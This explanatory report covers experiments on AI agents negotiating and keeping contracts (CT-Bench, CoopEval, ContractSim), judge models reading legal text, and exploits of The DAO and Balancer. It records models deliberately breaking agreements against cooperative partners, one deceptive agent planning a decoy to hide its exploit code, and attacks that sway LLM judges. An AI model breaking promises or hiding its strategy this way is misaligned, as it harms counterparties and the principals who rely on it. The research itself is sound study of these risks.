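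Wyse and colleagues trace the poor results of language contracts to what the agents did after signing. On the mutually dependent boards, both kinds of trading contract covered about 2.6 squares per game. The two players needed a total of four chips from each other, so they usually had to arrange the rest during play. Agents with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under language contracts. Agents that declined to trade cited their contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under language contracts and 74 per cent under coded ones. The agents seem to have relied on the contract even when it didn't cover everything they needed.

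This explanation is plausible, but the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be what caused it. A short list may also make it easier to see which squares are missing.

Errors by the judge model could be another cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves the judge approved, and in each the judge confused a square with a nearby one. They did not report how often the judge wrongly rejected a move, which could leave a player stranded. These rejections were probably not the main problem, since agents made about as many moves under language contracts as under coded ones.

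In a second version of the game, players swap chips immediately, so nobody has to trust a promise. Both players finished in 71 per cent of all games with coded trading contracts, 65 per cent with no contract and 53 per cent with language contracts. The advantage of coded contracts over no contract shrank from 19 percentage points to 6, as one would expect if their main benefit is to make promises reliable. Language contracts still did harm on the mutually dependent boards, where players with them earned 64 per cent of the maximum joint score, compared with 93 per cent without a contract.

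Most of these results come from a single game per board for each model and type of contract. As a check, Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on every board. The ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the share of games in which both players finished changed by about 10 percentage points for language contracts and by 3 or less for coded ones. The size of the gap between contract types is therefore less certain than their ranking.

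### Reliable and unreliable partners

Pairing a model with its own copy hides how much the value of a contract depends on the partner. Wyse and colleagues therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the mutually dependent boards. These are GPT-4.1's average scores when it moved first, with 20 games behind each figure:

| Partner | No contract | Language contract | Coded trading contract |
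|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4.5 | 69.5 | 54.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 | 22.8 | 54.0 |

In the games without a contract, Haiku-4.5 kept all 41 of its promises and Qwen-3-30B broke all 31 of its promises. GPT-4.1 did best against Haiku-4.5 with no contract. Against Qwen-3-30B, it did much better with a language contract than with none, and better still with a coded contract. So the finding that language contracts are worse than none depends on having a partner that would have cooperated anyway.

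### Who gained on unequal boards

On the asymmetric boards, coded trading contracts mainly helped the weaker player, Blue. Blue's average score was 68 per cent higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly.

Red could have gained too. Each time Blue pays for Red to cross a blue square, Red keeps a chip worth 5 points. Blue scores nothing unless it finishes, so it can still gain by paying for several of Red's moves in return for help. But Red has to plan a new route over blue squares while it negotiates, and Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often missed these opportunities. Without a contract, no model raised both players' scores above what they could have reached without interacting. With contracts, this happened on 6 to 10 per cent of the asymmetric boards, depending on the type of contract.

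Points contracts made it easier for Red to use its stronger position. On 39 per cent of the asymmetric boards, the contract required only one player to give the other points. For the two Qwen models, the figure was 74 per cent. In one negotiation between copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points from Blue and settled for 18, promising nothing in return.

The split also depended on who made the opening offer and what the players could see. Red always made the opening offer, and with points contracts it secured around 60 per cent of the negotiated points even on boards where neither player had a stronger position. On the asymmetric boards, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden.

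### Payment contracts in four dilemmas

CT-Bench has one kind of game and mostly pairs identical models. *CoopEval*, published by Tewolde and colleagues in April 2026, tested a wider range of games and model combinations. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In most experiments, every possible combination of the six played together.

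The agents faced four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them.

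With payment contracts, each agent first proposed a set of payments that depended on the agents' actions. The agents then voted for any proposals they approved of, with ties broken at random. The winning contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. The agents then chose their actions. Each agent's instructions were to maximize its own points.

Tewolde and colleagues put the results on a scale where 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

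| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with a player's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Payment contract | 80% |

Contracts recovered most of the gain in every dilemma, from about 71 per cent in the traveler's dilemma to 88 per cent in the public goods game. They had an advantage because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and weaker models could accept it without designing it themselves. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were less consistent about handing their decisions to a mediator, which helps explain why mediators did worse.

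Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but fell to 2 per cent without a mechanism.

The gains from contracts were uneven here too. The two Gemini models averaged 106 and 114 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Averages above 100 per cent are possible because contracts move points between players. Claude averaged 56 per cent, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 without any mechanism, although the first figure is very uncertain. An agent can evidently sign a binding agreement that leaves its principal worse off than if there were no agreement.

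Contracts may also be too complicated for some models. In the stag hunt, a simpler game where cooperating is the best choice if the other player also cooperates, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to cooperate reliably under contracts but cooperated reliably under every other mechanism.

All the contracts in *CoopEval* are formal rules that attach payments to actions, and software always observes those actions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that enforceable terms help agents cooperate. But it includes no agreements in natural language, so we cannot use it to judge whether code is better than text.

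It also lacks a test of discussion without enforcement. Tewolde and colleagues left this out because talk does not change the payoffs, so defecting remains the better choice in theory. However, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that in groups of identical models without a leader, average cooperation rose from 59 per cent with no communication to 92 per cent when agents could send public messages. Those groups started from a much higher level of cooperation than the agents in *CoopEval*, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, some of the effect of a contract may come from agents signalling their intentions through proposals and votes. Separating the effect of signalling from that of enforcement would require testing contracts that agents negotiate and approve but nobody enforces.

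### Agents that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium requires agents that can write programs and understand each other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs.

They first collected 239 programs that play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognizing familiar strategies by name.

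Even the best model misread about one program in eight when answering a yes-or-no question about the simplest possible opponent. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. Some of those errors may be due to chance, because the correct answer came from running the program, and these programs can behave differently from one run to the next.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other in two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt their opponent by taking coins of its colour. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing. After ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, or one Coin Game match, each agent could study its opponent's last program and write a new one. The agents did this ten times in each of ten independent runs.

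Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told selfish agents only to maximize their score, cooperative agents to do so cooperatively, and deceptive agents to deceive their opponents where this would help. All three types did best against cooperative agents. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to an extent that the researchers describe as moderate. The cooperative agents often wrote defences against their opponents' earlier programs.

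One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent followed a predictable rule. It planned a program that would predict and exploit the opponent's next move, and planned to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple strategy. The finished program made the predictions but left out the decoy. An agent that can write its own commitment can also try to disguise it, so the other side may not understand the code even if it can read it.

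The programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first set of rounds, and this fell sharply afterwards. Agents instead studied their opponents between matches and wrote new programs in response. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules, such as copying the opponent's previous move. These results show that agents can adapt to visible strategies, but they are weaker evidence that the programs cooperate by inspecting each other during play.

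In a smaller but more direct test of inspection, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. Across ten runs, these programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, even though the agents had not coordinated on the code. This suggests a way around the fragility of Tennenholtz's matching program. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and copying the opponent when the code was hard to judge, so similarity may not explain all of the cooperation. The test also included no opponents that tried to imitate a cooperative program and then defect.

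The researchers also simulated which types of agent would spread over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score replaced both other types. Readable code can support cooperation, but these results do not suggest that it reliably causes cooperative agents to spread.

### Unforeseen events, correction and newer models

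The three experiments use small games with fixed rules, where software has access to all the relevant facts and the mechanisms that move chips or points work as intended. These conditions favour agreements written in code. A natural-language agreement is supposed to be most useful when something happens that the parties did not foresee, but CT-Bench contains no such event.

For example, suppose a square on Blue's agreed route closed after signing. Under a coded contract, Blue would still be entitled to a chip for the closed square, and to nothing for the detour. A judge model might infer from the conversation that Red had agreed to help Blue reach the goal, and let Blue use the chip elsewhere. But it might also infer an obligation that Red never accepted. The experiment would have to include such changes to show which form handles them better. Wyse and colleagues suggest that coded contracts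 may do less well in volatile environments.

Coded contracts in CT-Bench also did not have to cover everything, because players could fill the gaps with informal trades. Those trades were an important part of the coded version's success. The result is evidence for using precise, enforceable terms for part of a relationship while leaving room for later deals. It is weaker evidence about a program that must settle the whole relationship in advance.

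The experiments measure how often agents reach good outcomes. None gave a human principal a way to appeal, pause a transfer or reverse a bad result, so they don't measure how easily people can correct one. If the judge in CT-Bench approved a payment for the wrong square, nobody could return the chip. If Claude accepted an unfavourable payment contract in *CoopEval*, nobody could release Claude from it.

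Newer models might change the results, especially if they are better at tracking which points a conversation settled. All six models in CT-Bench date from 2025, and their results show no clear trend with size. The gap between coded and language contracts shrank from 39 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model to 15 for the larger one, but in the Llama family it grew from 4 points for the smaller Scout to 32 for the larger Maverick.

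*From Apology to Action* (November 2026) gives examples of messages that newer models exchanged in repeated games where nobody enforced their promises. In one game, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. In another, Claude proposed that both agents cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. These exchanges were selected, so they do not show how often each model keeps its word. But they suggest that newer models still need some reason to keep their promises. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* similarly found that agents break language contracts when it suits them.

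## Experiments with language agreements that agents can break or misread

In CT-Bench, software carried out both kinds of trading contract, so an agent that had signed could not refuse to pay. Under an ordinary natural-language contract, an agent can refuse, and *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and colleagues) measures how three recent models use that freedom. Someone also has to interpret a natural-language agreement before it can be enforced, and other researchers have tested how reliably models interpret legal text.

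### A catering contract with no enforcement

Sajja and colleagues built a test suite called ContractSim around a catering deal. A customer with $200 wants pizza, pasta and soup, and a caterer makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The two agents exchange messages and draft contracts for up to 50 rounds. If they agree, the deal runs for 11 weeks. In odd-numbered weeks the customer decides how much to pay, and in even-numbered weeks the caterer buys ingredients and cooks. They cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and nothing forces either to keep to the terms.

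The game has six versions, which differ in how uncertain the caterer's supplies are and how much money is at stake. In the two most uncertain versions, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal probability, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil before each round of cooking. Only the caterer knows these odds.

To score the agents, the researchers treat a contract as a constraint on both parties' behaviour. A policy is a plan for what an agent will do in every situation it might observe. Let *C*(*τ*) equal 1 if a complete history of payments and deliveries *τ* satisfies every term, and 0 otherwise. A pair of policies *π* complies with the contract if

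P(*C*(*τ*) = 1 | *π*) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is 5 per cent. A caterer that buys so few ingredients that it would fall short one time in ten is therefore not following a compliant policy, even if it is lucky and delivers everything. The definition also covers contingent terms, such as one that lets the caterer make up for missing soup in the next delivery.

Three benchmark agents follow from this definition:

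- The rational complier chooses the policy that earns it the most among those that keep the contract, assuming that the other side will keep it too.
- The rational exploiter chooses whatever earns the most against a complier. In this game, it pays or delivers nothing.
- The rational conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops performing.

Sajja and colleagues prove that conditional compliance can be the best plan for an agent whose partner can see the plan before signing. The partner would refuse a deal with an agent that planned to exploit it badly, and would lose by exploiting an agent that retaliates. This reasoning is weaker for small breaches near the end of a deal. If a customer withholds only the last payment, the caterer may still be better off than with no deal, and it can't retaliate by withholding food because it has already delivered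 all of it.

### How often the agents broke their contracts

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on 180 contracts written in advance, so that poor negotiation would not affect the results. They told each model to maximize its own payoff. This table shows how often each model broke the contract first when its partner was a conditional complier, and its average payoff. The customer's payoff is its unspent money plus the value it places on the food.

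| Agent | Broke the contract as customer | Payoff as customer | Broke the contract as caterer | Payoff as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $347 | 42% | $54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $356 | 16% | $41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | $366 | 29% | $55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | $344 | 3% | $49 |

The models defected against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. As customer, GPT-5.6-Sol typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the final payment. It kept to the contract on 83 per cent of its turns and earned $22 more than the conditional complier.

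One of the 180 contracts shows why a caterer might stop too. It requires five deliveries of two pizzas, two pastas and two soups for a total of $180. The customer pays $130 of this in the first two payment weeks, which helps the caterer buy ingredients, since it starts with only $40. After the payment in week 7, the caterer still owes two deliveries but can expect only $7 more. The ingredients for those deliveries would cost about $48 at average prices, even if nothing spoiled or went missing. The customer can end the contract after a breach, but the caterer would lose only the remaining $7. In one game, Claude Opus 5 reasoned similarly and deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

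The agents broke contracts about as often when a careful caterer could keep them 95 per cent of the time as when it could keep them only 55 per cent of the time, so hard-to-meet terms do not explain the pattern. Adding clauses that excused some shortfalls also made little difference.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read each agent's written reasoning and classify the agent's first breach. Averaged across the three models, 94 per cent of customers' breaches and 56 per cent of caterers' were deliberate. Another 36 per cent of caterers' breaches were planning failures, in which the agent meant to comply but failed to, usually because it lacked the ingredients or cash. In the remaining breaches, 6 per cent for customers and 9 per cent for caterers, the agent misread the terms and thought it was complying. These shares are preliminary, since one model assigned the labels in a single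 pass and many of GPT-5.6-Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning.

The researchers rewrote the most uncertain low-value game as a contract for AI hosting, keeping the structure but making the sums of money 1,000 times larger. Across both roles and all types of partner, Claude's rate of unprovoked breach rose from 32 to 57 per cent and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 58 to 70 per cent, while Gemini's barely changed. The experiment does not separate the effect of the new story from that of the larger sums.

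Defection fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, when the prompt told agents not to break the contract first or warned them that they could lose future contracts with the same partner if they did. But the agents also earned less. With both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards that of the conditional complier, and caterers earned substantially less than the complier did. A principal who wants the highest payoff from a single deal therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other side may have no way to check the prompt.

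The models were better at protecting themselves. They stopped performing in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games in which a partner broke the contract first. But some were slow to stop. As caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $20 to customers that never paid anything.

### Contingency clauses that nobody wrote

In ContractSim, agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they did not add clauses allowing substitutions or late delivery unless the researchers prompted them to. Ordinary language should make such clauses easy to write, and the agents were free to add them. For example, a caterer that expects spoilage could ask to replace a missing pizza with two pastas or to deliver it later.

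This hurt them most when supplies were unpredictable. With high uncertainty and low stakes, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models reached contracts that, on average, benefited both sides. When uncertainty was equally high but more money was at stake, 7 of 9 did, and all of them did in the four versions with less uncertainty. Good deals were possible even in the most difficult version, since a simple negotiating program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them found mutually beneficial contracts there without seeing the other side's private information.

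The agents added contingency clauses when the prompt suggested them, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep. Sajja and colleagues calculated that well-designed clauses could have raised payoffs without making contracts less reliable, so the agents evidently had trouble designing them. At least for the models tested, this result weakens the hope that cheap AI drafting will fill the gaps economists expect in contracts.

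ContractSim also reveals little about the broad standards that give language agreements much of their flexibility. Its prompts required agents to state every price, delivery and payment explicitly, which would have ruled out an agreement to refund "a fair part of the price". The researchers left heavily incomplete contracts for later work.

### How consistently models read legal text

Models read explicit terms well but have more trouble with vague or missing ones. Sajja and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to turn the 159 final agreements into structured data, and a manual check found no errors. The judge model in CT-Bench was also wrong about very few of the moves it approved.

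*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4 and 14 open models, most of them small, interpret vague terms in 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to the car and to "car accessories" in or on it. An accident damages a GPS navigation system in the car, and the model must decide whether the policy covers the loss. The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of the answers, asked whether the person was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

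In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording changed the answer. GPT-4 answered all nine wordings consistently in only 5 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models answered consistently in only a third of cases.

The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority view in 83 per cent of scenarios after the researchers adjusted its scale to fit the human answers. Answering "covered" every time would have matched 61 per cent. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor, and her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured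 paying the claim, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered it.

Models can also give inconsistent answers when the wording stays the same. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at its minimum.

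All these models are old, and newer ones appear more consistent. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in wording. Its answers still did not match people's judgments well, so a judge model can be more predictable and still be consistently wrong.

### Recovering a term that the parties left out

The best evidence on missing terms comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), in which Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. The clause the parties had written determined the right answer. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The 465 members of the public averaged 55 per cent, the 48 lawyers and judges 59 per cent, and six models from 2026 averaged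 88 per cent.

Part of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. Given only a contract's title, the models still chose correctly 68 per cent of the time. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60 per cent. In a larger test with 119 recent contracts, the models were right 87 per cent of the time. They scored 94 per cent when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule and 60 per cent when it did not.

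One contract was between a bottle supplier and a tea company. In the dispute, the tea company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. Many lawyers answered that only a signed purchase order would oblige it to pay. This was a sensible guess, but the hidden clause also covered bottles made because of a forecast. The models did better than the lawyers on this question but got the price wrong. In the 84 runs where they correctly found that the tea company had to pay, they never chose the price rule in the hidden clause and nearly always chose the price listed elsewhere in the contract.

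This is a particular risk for agents that make unusual agreements. The computing purchase example assumed that a careful judge model errs in 10 per cent of disputes, which made natural language the better form once unforeseen cases exceeded 1.2 per cent of deals. If the model were wrong 40 per cent of the time, as it was on unusual clauses, the threshold would rise to 4.8 per cent. Disputes over small computing contracts may be easier or harder to judge than those clauses.

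A hidden clause also differs from a true gap because the parties agreed on the clause. If they never thought about an outage, or disagreed about it and signed anyway, there may be no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their method helps little when the parties disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap. They suspect that in most live disputes the parties had agreed on the missing term, or would have if they had thought about it, but they call this a guess.

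### When judge models share their mistakes

Asking several models can help catch a judge model's mistakes, but it works best if the models make different mistakes. In the test with 119 contracts, all six models missed the same five. If their errors had been independent, the chance of at least one such shared miss would have been less than one in a thousand. On two of the five contracts, all six also chose the same wrong answer. Each of the five clauses reversed a usual rule, so a panel of models can agree on a wrong answer about terms that the parties deliberately changed.

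*Magis-Bench* (2026) also found close agreement among four judge models that ranked other models' answers to tasks set for magistrates. Their agreement was 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This shows that they favor similar qualities in legal writing, but two models could rank answers alike and still interpret a clause differently.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) is more relevant to the problem of interpretation. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. They agreed where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules did not cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly chose the one most examiners preferred. Choosing a judge model for its agreement with a human panel would therefore tend to favor the majority's reading.

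*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) names the general problem that a model can reduce a term to a single meaning when reasonable people would disagree about it. If this happens in a language agreement, the losing party might never learn that its own reading was reasonable, which would make it harder to know when to appeal.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used five judge models to represent a range of reasonable readers, because the models interpreted the same rules differently by default. Courts use established principles to narrow the possible readings of a statute, and the paper tested whether naming such a principle in the prompt made the models more consistent. Parties to a language agreement could choose a principle when they sign, for example that the judge should read unclear terms against whoever drafted them.

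### Parties that try to influence the judge

If a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, a party can keep rewording the question until it gets the answer it wants. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". Arbel and Hoffman propose a "choice of model" clause, which names the model in the contract before any dispute arises. In court, each side would also disclose its prompt and the version of the model it used, and a human judge would treat the outputs as evidence. In a dispute over a $1,000 computing purchase, the judge would often cost more than the amount at stake.

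If a single model decides the case and is named in advance, a dishonest party knows which model it must persuade and can try out different contract terms on it before signing.

People can also write text that sways a judge model. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) found that the most effective method tested succeeded in 43 to 74 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. Contract disputes are especially exposed to this kind of manipulation because the parties write the agreement and supply much of the evidence.

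### Which failures enforcement would cure

Enforcement works best against an agent that understands its obligation but refuses to perform it. If a program had held the catering customers' money and released it on delivery, GPT-5.6-Sol could not have withheld the final payment. Most breaches by customers were deliberate refusals to pay, which enforcement should prevent.

A program would do less about the caterers, because it can withhold or refund money but cannot make a pizza when the ingredients have spoiled. Holding back payment until each delivery would discourage deliberate breaches, but a caterer with $40 might then be unable to buy what it needs. The parties would have to give up some protection against dishonest caterers to be able to hire one with little money.

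The effect of a misreading depends on who makes it. If a customer wrongly believes that it owes nothing, an accurate judge with power over the money can correct the mistake. If the judge misreads the contract, it will enforce its own mistake. Without enforcement, a dishonest party could ignore a correct ruling, but a wronged party could also refuse to pay while it argued its case. A judge model with direct control of money removes that protection, so the parties need some way to appeal its rulings.

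Enforcement cannot supply a term the parties never agreed on. A judge model can suggest the term that similar contracts usually include, which will often be acceptable for a routine deal. When it isn't acceptable, the parties need to have already chosen someone to decide.

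## The record of flaws in coded agreements

The software that enforced agreements in CT-Bench and the other experiments worked as its makers intended, but programs that hold real money sometimes do not. A program executes mistakes in its code as reliably as its intended terms, and attackers have exploited hundreds of programs on blockchains.

### The DAO

The DAO, a program on Ethereum, opened in April 2016 as an investment fund with no managers or board. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The program was to pay the chosen projects and pass any profits back to investors. The fund raised about 11.5 million ether, worth more than $150 million in late May.

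Investors could also withdraw their money, and the flaw was in how the program handled withdrawals. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the attacker could request the same ether several times before the program updated its record of the balance.

Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a fund holds $1,000, of which one member owns $100. For each withdrawal, the program looks up the member's share, pays it out and then sets the recorded share to zero. The member gets two more requests in before the program reaches that last step:

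| | Paid to the member | Member's recorded share | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| After the first payment | $100 | $100 | $900 |
| After the second payment | $200 | $100 | $800 |
| After the third payment | $300 | $100 | $700 |
| After the record changes | $300 | $0 | $700 |

The fund now owes its other members $900 but has only $700. Each step followed the code. The members assumed that nobody could withdraw the same share twice, but nothing in the code prevented it.

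On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved 3.6 million ether, almost a third of The DAO's money, into a separate account. Estimates of the stolen ether's value range from $50 million, at about $14 per ether, to $70 million, at about $19.

Programmers already knew about this type of flaw. One had pointed it out publicly, and a blog post discussed it on 9 June. By 14 June others had proposed fixes, but nobody had the authority to make them without the approval of The DAO's members. The attack came three days later, before the members had approved them.

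The DAO's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it in words. Some people concluded that the attack was unethical but valid, because it broke no rule in the code. On that view nobody had breached the agreement, so there was nothing to correct. Others thought that the investors had agreed to a venture fund and that the code was a faulty attempt to write one. Grigg had taken a similar position a year earlier. In practice, most of Ethereum's operators sided with the investors by adopting the hard fork that returned their money.

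### A rounding error in Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where people trade one token for another out of shared pools, and a formula in each pool sets the price. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained more than $100 million from pools in Balancer's second version, across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer had been running for years, so the failure is harder to blame on haste than that of The DAO, which was seven weeks old when it was attacked.

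The security firm Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the loss to a rounding error. When a trader asked for a certain amount of a token, the program should have rounded that amount up before calculating the price. It rounded down instead, so it charged slightly too little. Balancer's programmers had noted in a comment beside the calculation that it rounded every amount in the same direction and that they expected the impact to be minimal.

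Balancer's rounding error was negligible in ordinary trades. Suppose a pool charges $1 per token and ignores fractions of a token when it calculates the bill. A trader who takes 1,000,000.9 tokens pays $1,000,000, an undercharge of less than one part in a million, while one who takes 1.9 tokens pays $1 and gets almost half of them free. Balancer's formula was more complicated and its units far smaller, but its error also became serious only when a pool's balances were very low, a condition the attackers found a way to create.

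Published figures for the loss differ. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gave $128 million on the day, citing the security firm Cyvers, while some other early counts were nearer $116 million. A second firm, PeckShield, also counted $128 million, but CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* shows that this total covered several copies of Balancer as well as the original, and included $12.9 million on a blockchain called Berachain. Without Berachain, the total is about $115 million, so much of the gap may come from differences in what each firm counted.

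Balancer's own post-mortem later put the total at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. That figure appears to include $19.3 million that an emergency pause stopped the attackers from taking. After the pause and other rescues, the attackers still held $75.4 million. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it would close, though the exchange was to keep running.

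### What audits and proofs establish

Balancer had been through 11 audits, according to CryptoSlate's title. In an audit, outside specialists read a program and test it for flaws. Their conclusions apply only to the version and parts they examined. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, write that the firm audited earlier versions of the code, before the flaw existed.

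Trail of Bits came closer to finding the flaw. Its first audit, in April 2021, also predated the flaw but found similar rounding problems. In October 2021 it reported a problem with how another type of pool used Balancer's mathematical library. The auditors could not tell whether anyone could profit from the problem, so they rated its severity "undetermined". In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that the attackers later drained, but explicitly excluded the library. Trail of Bits now says that the attackers used the vulnerability it had reported in 2021.

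The firm adds that few people in 2021 saw rounding as a major risk, because the largest thefts of that period had other causes. Attackers turned to arithmetic flaws as the more obvious ones became scarce. An audit's findings therefore depend partly on which attacks the auditors and their clients consider likely.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. It is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. Let *B* be the set of everything the program can do, *S* everything that the stated properties allow, and *I* everything that the parties would accept. The proof establishes

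*B* ⊆ *S*,

meaning that the program never does anything the stated properties forbid. The parties need *B* ⊆ *I*. That follows only if *S* ⊆ *I*, meaning that the properties rule out everything the parties would object to. No proof about the program can establish this, because *I* exists only in the parties' intentions. An exploit can lie inside both *B* and *S* but outside *I*.

The fund with $1,000 illustrates the problem. Three properties all sound like protection against theft, but the faulty program has two of them:

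| Property | True of the three withdrawals? |
|---|---|
| The fund never pays out more than it holds. | Yes. It paid $300 out of $1,000. |
| No payment exceeds the member's recorded share at that moment. | Yes. Each payment was $100, and the record still showed $100. |
| A member's withdrawals never add up to more than the member's original share. | No. The member owned $100 and received $300. |

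Something similar happened at Balancer. In 2022 Certora proved that users' holdings in the stable pools never added up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets to it. Neither property ruled out a trader gaining a little on each swap. The proofs also used a simplified version of the pool's arithmetic, which Certora says can hide small rounding errors that build up.

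With hindsight, Certora identified two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping a token for another and back should never leave a trader with more than before, and no operation should lower the value of a share in the pool. These properties were hard to think of beforehand, though they are easy to state in ordinary language and most of Balancer's users would presumably have agreed to them.

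Verification can be incomplete in the same way as a contract, because a verifier who doesn't foresee a way to profit from rounding won't try to prove that the code prevents it. Stating intentions separately from the code still helps, because it gives auditors, verifiers and later judges something to compare the code with. If The DAO's terms had said that no investor could withdraw more than their share, and that this rule prevailed over the code, the attacker would have had a much weaker case.

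Trail of Bits recommends backup safeguards that do not depend on foreseeing the flaw, such as time delays, limits on how fast money can leave, and a way to pause the program. If the imaginary fund allowed no more than $150 of withdrawals a day, the member could take only one $100 payment before somebody had a chance to notice. But an honest member who owned $400 would need three days to withdraw it. If somebody can pause withdrawals, members also have to trust that person not to trap their money.

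### How much the flaws have cost

Reported totals for stolen cryptocurrency are a poor measure of how often coded agreements fail, because they also include losses from stolen keys and fraud. A thief who steals a key can order a transfer that the program correctly allows. A promoter who raises money for a fake project could commit the same fraud with a paper agreement. Trail of Bits lists stolen keys among the main causes of the largest thefts in 2021 and 2022 and says that they remained a significant risk in 2025.

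For *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from a public collection of 690 reconstructed attacks, removed duplicates and cases they could not resolve, and classified the remaining 541 by what was wrong in the contract's code. The attacks took place between 2020 and 2026 and earned the attackers about $1.1 billion in total.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
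| Accounting error | The program miscalculates what it holds or owes. | 32% |
| Price manipulation | An attacker distorts a price that the program relies on. | 23% |
| Access control | The program lets the wrong person give an order. | 18% |
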